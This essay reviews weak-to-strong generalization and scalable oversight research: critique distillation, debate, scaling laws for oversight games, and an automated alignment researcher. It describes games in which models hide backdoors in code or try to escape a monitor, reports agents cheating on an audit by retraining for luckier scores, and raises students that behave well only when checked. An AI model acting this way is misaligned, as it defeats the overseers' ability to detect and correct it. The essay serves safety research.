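Training a model on human preferences works when people can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns and colleagues imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked and is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. People would be weak supervisors, and their ratings would be weak labels.

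In the three-run comparison, the small model represents those people and the large model represents the future system. Researchers can run this experiment today with any two models, without waiting for human raters. Whether the results carry over depends on how closely a small model's mistakes resemble human mistakes and a large model's knowledge resembles that of a system more capable than humans.

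### Two ways the experiments may be too easy

Burns and colleagues point out that human mistakes may be easier for a model to imitate than a small model's mistakes. Human writing contains many errors, and a model trained on it probably has a good internal representation of what a person would say. The large models in the experiments had little reason to learn how one particular small model goes wrong. In the earlier example with a million features, the feature for truth matched 700 of the 1,000 labels. If people had written the labels, a feature for "what a person would believe" might match 900 of them, and training would favour it over the feature for truth.

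The other difference is that today's large models have already read human-level answers in pretraining. A weak label on an ethics question only has to point toward the kind of answer that people have written down many times. A system that knew things no person knows might have learned them by predicting data, without ever seeing them stated, and that knowledge could be harder to elicit.

Both differences suggest that the experiments overstate how well human supervision would work, but they don't show by how much. Burns and colleagues propose having third graders supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those from weak model supervisors. They also propose training a reward model on weak labels and using it for reinforcement learning, to see whether it stays reliable when a student model is trained to score highly on it.

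### Learning what the supervisor wants to hear

A student model could learn to predict its supervisor's answers without learning the task itself. This risk grows as the gap between student and supervisor widens, because a slightly stronger student may be unable to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes, but a much stronger one could learn to predict them. If so, weak-to-strong generalization would fail once the gap became large enough. More labels could make the problem worse by giving the student more evidence about how the supervisor answers.

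The evidence is mixed. Shi and colleagues argue that strong models pick up wrong labels because they are able to fit their training data. In the original experiments, though, a wider capability gap between supervisor and model was harmful in chess but not on the language tasks.

Burns and colleagues reply that the supervisor only has to elicit what the student already knows. If a model can write complicated code, for example, it should also be able to tell whether that code follows the user's instructions.

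If so, a developer could limit the total influence of the labels. Suppose a student starts with even odds between two rules, and each weak label doubles the odds in favour of one of them. After ten labels the odds are 1,024 to 1. If each label instead counts half as much as the one before, the odds never exceed 4 to 1. The labels can then guide the student without overwhelming what it learned in pretraining. The developer would still have to decide how much influence to allow, which is difficult without knowing how reliable the labels are.

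The reply gives a reason to think that the student can find the right answer, but the student may also be able to predict the supervisor's answer well. The developer therefore needs a further signal that favours the right answer. Burns and colleagues suggest several that don't require the developer to have correct answers. The student should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, training should not have to change the model much, and the student's answers should be consistent across different wordings of a question. But a student that predicts human opinion could also pass the consistency check wherever human opinion is consistent.

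### Asking the supervisor only for criticism

Scalable oversight methods help people or weak models supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check on their own. These methods aim to improve the supervision, whereas weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student going beyond it.

One approach is to give the supervisor an easier job than solving the problem or deciding whether the answer is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model reads the strong model's answer and suggests what to reconsider, such as a missing condition or an unchecked special case.

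In the first experiment, which involved no training, the strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one attempt per question.

| Test | Weak critic | Strong model | Strong model alone | After critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4-14B | 50.5 | 52.0 |
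| IFEval (instruction following) | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4-14B | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 75.0 |

On the AIME problems, the weak model scored only 40% on its own, so it helped with problems it often couldn't solve. But the gain there amounts to two of the 60 problems.

The gain on IFEval is much larger, but the critiques may not account for most of it. The strong model also had a chance to revise its answer, and the experiment has no control in which it revises without a critique. Jin and colleagues tested deliberately bad critiques, choosing ones that had led the strong model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, where such critiques existed. They gave the model 16 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompts on which it succeeded at least once. The strong model succeeded on 77.8% of prompts alone, 88.0% with the bad critiques and 90.8% with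 the ordinary ones. Nearly four-fifths of the gain therefore remained with the bad critiques, which suggests that revising was useful in itself.

The bad critiques did remove the whole gain on the science questions when success was again defined as at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. But that measure is hard to interpret for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options succeeds 99% of the time. A model can improve its score just by varying its answers more.

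#### Training the model to do without the critique

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to behave as if it had received the critique. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, works as follows:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question, and the weak model criticises each answer.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the critique. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
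3. For each critique it keeps, the strong model goes back over its original answer with the critique in its prompt, and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position.
4. A copy of the strong model that can't see the critique trains to match those probabilities.
5. The updated model writes new answers, the weak model criticises them, and the process repeats.

In this kind of distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information. Suppose an answer divides by *x* without checking whether *x* could be zero, and the critique suggests looking at special cases. With the critique in its prompt, the model gives a higher probability to words that begin such a check. The student learns to give those words a higher probability without seeing the critique.

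On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7% over two passes through the training questions. On 121 science questions kept out of training, the score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth pass. The peak is optimistic because the researchers identified it from the scores on those same questions. The final gain was about one question, so the evidence for the method is much better for instruction following than for science.

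Jin and colleagues argue that critiques are easier to provide than labels, but they don't report how well the strong model does when it trains on the weak model's answers. They compare the trained models only with the same models before training. Their results therefore don't show that a weak supervisor's time is better spent writing critiques than labelling.

The second step also requires correct answers, which a supervisor of a more capable model may not have. A developer who has them could reward the strong model for correct answers without using a critic. The method would need another way to recognise misleading critiques when nobody knows the answers.

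### Debate as a source of better labels

In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument alone may recognise it once the opposing model points it out. The judge's decisions can then serve as labels to train a strong student.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) applied this to a set of science questions. One model argued that a proposed answer was correct and another that it was wrong. After several rounds, the weak model read their final explanations and labelled the answer, and the strong student trained on these labels.

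In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used debate at an earlier stage. They fine-tuned the weak model on correct labels, with the strong model's debates as added context, so it could learn to extract trustworthy information from an untrustworthy source. The weak model then labelled data for the strong one. This combination improved results on the language tasks from OpenAI's original study.

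*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports that combining the judgments of several weak models made the labels more robust. This worked better when the weak models had learned from differently sampled debates, presumably because they were then less likely to share the same mistakes. Debate also outperformed the other oversight methods tested. But the weak models still learned from correct labels before they labelled anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate could replace those labels.

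#### How capable the judge has to be

For debate to work, the judge has to be able to follow the argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested debate on code and logic problems and found that it improved on the alternatives when the judge was above a threshold of capability. The successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. These judges were weaker than their debaters but still very capable.

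*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a weakened judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. Giving the first debater an extra turn to answer its opponent's criticism made this judge's verdicts more reliable, and the model trained on those verdicts became more accurate. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, the extra turn made no difference.

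The two findings are compatible if debate is most useful to a judge that can follow the arguments but couldn't easily solve the problem alone. Debate also didn't fully compensate for the judge's lost ability, since the weakened judge remained much less reliable than the ordinary one when both saw one argument and one reply.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger opponent. They had language models play four games, and gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

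$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

An overseer and an opponent with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the overseer's chance is about 9%. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise steadily with general capability, and level off once the model plays as well as possible.

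The games represent different problems of oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument and chooses an answer, without seeing the material the debaters can use.
- In Backdoor Code, an opponent hides a malicious behaviour in a program, and the overseer tries to detect it. The altered program must still pass its original tests.
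- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the escape succeeded.

General capability didn't help both sides equally. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating them. Similarly, stronger monitors did better in Wargames, while stronger escapers gained little. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attackers more than the overseers, but this was because stronger attackers were more likely to produce a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than a weaker model's. The design of the task can therefore matter as much as the capability gap between the two sides.

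#### Overseeing in several steps

A developer can divide a large capability gap between supervisor and model into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. This resembles the bootstrapping that helped with weak chess labels, though here every step has to succeed.

Suppose each additional point of general capability adds one point to a model's skill as either overseer or opponent, and an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Against an opponent 800 points more capable, the advantage disappears and the overseer succeeds half the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 400 points, each step succeeds 91% of the time, so both succeed 83% of the time. Five equal steps raise the overall chance to 88%, but more than five lower it because each adds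 another opportunity to fail.

Adding steps doesn't help if the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable model. A weaker overseer then has less than a 50% chance of success at every step, and each extra step is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case.

They used the ratings from their four games to estimate the chance of success when the opponent is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability. These figures assume the best number of steps for each game:

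| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge that guesses would be right 50% of the time, so a result of 51.7% in Debate means that the judge is getting almost nothing from the debate. This figure is much higher than those for the other games, but they are not directly comparable because random play almost never succeeds in those games. The estimated chances of successful oversight fall further as the capability gap between supervisor and model grows.

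These are rough estimates of how oversight would work outside the games. Engels and colleagues measured single contests and calculated the results of longer chains by assuming the steps were independent. In practice, an overseer that misses a flaw in its successor could pass that flaw down the chain. The opponents also behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, so real attacks could be harder to spot.

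Even a low failure rate can matter if developers rely on the process repeatedly. If each use carries a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after 69 uses is about 50%. An oversight method may therefore need to be far more reliable than the small differences in most weak-to-strong experiments can show.

### A weaker model that does the research

A weak supervisor can also help by finding better ways to train the strong model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual training in safe and honest behaviour.

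Sonnet 5 had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. It designed sets of training examples, but the training procedure was fixed. The researchers scored the results with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another rates the responses. They rejected solutions that made any of the ten problems significantly worse, made the trained model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

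Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic reports that this solution closed 65% of the safety gap, the distance between the early checkpoint's score and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through the company's full training, closed 72%.

This is weak-led research, which differs from training on weak labels. Sonnet 5 worked out which examples would improve the audit score, so the strong model didn't have to learn by copying Sonnet 5. Chen and colleagues report that in the study's main experiments, where Opus 4.8 agents trained much smaller models, Anthropic forbade the agents from distilling their own good behaviour into those models. The rule presumably applied to the Sonnet 5 experiment too. The April 2026 study also used AI agents as researchers,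 but to find better ways of training on a weak teacher's labels.

Weak models' judgments may still have had an influence through the audit. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and rated the responses, following written criteria. If such a judge consistently overlooked some form of bad behaviour, a researcher guided by its ratings would have no reason to correct that behaviour, much as repeated filtering with a biased verifier passes on the verifier's bias.

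#### How much the result can support

The capability gap between researcher and student was small. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the Opus checkpoint 158. People supervising a system far beyond human level would face a much wider gap. The checkpoint had also received some earlier training on relevant examples, so Sonnet 5's data may have brought out behaviour it had already partly learned, which would help explain why so few examples had such a large effect.

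The 65% figure is also the best of more than 50 attempts on the audit that guided the search, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. In the main experiments, the researchers chose methods using other tests and kept Petri as a final check. The best methods generally reduced bad behaviour on Petri, including in models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had trained. This supports the broader claim that AI agents can find methods that generalise, but in those experiments the agents were stronger than the models they trained.

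Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. I don't read this as a direct comparison of methods, because a company's full training has to do more than improve scores on ten measured behaviours.

Chen and colleagues list several other limits. Some failures are so new or rare that no test for them exists, and an audit is only a substitute for observing a model in use. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Harder problems might appear only during tasks that take days, which would make each experiment much slower.

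The methods may also have reduced abilities that the study's tests could not measure precisely. In the main experiments, the method chosen for each of the ten problems lowered the IFEval score, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These methods still passed the capability check because it used only 200 prompts, too few to confidently distinguish such losses from chance. Better behaviour on an audit is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept all its abilities.

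Finally, a supervisor that delegates research has to trust the researcher's results. The monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiments, mostly retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### When nobody has the answers

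Most of these methods relied on correct answers or established tests at some stage. There is no evidence on whether they work for tasks where nobody has the answers, such as judging a new scientific theory or a plan whose effects will take decades to appear.

Researchers can approximate this situation with what Burns and colleagues call sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on questions they can't answer and experts mark the results afterwards. This tests whether supervision can work beyond the supervisor's own knowledge, as long as the experts' answers aren't used in training or in choosing the method. But it covers only questions that some person can answer, so it leaves out the harder cases, where there are no experts to ask.

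These experiments also provide little evidence about students that have reasons to appear compliant, which might behave well only when a supervisor could check.
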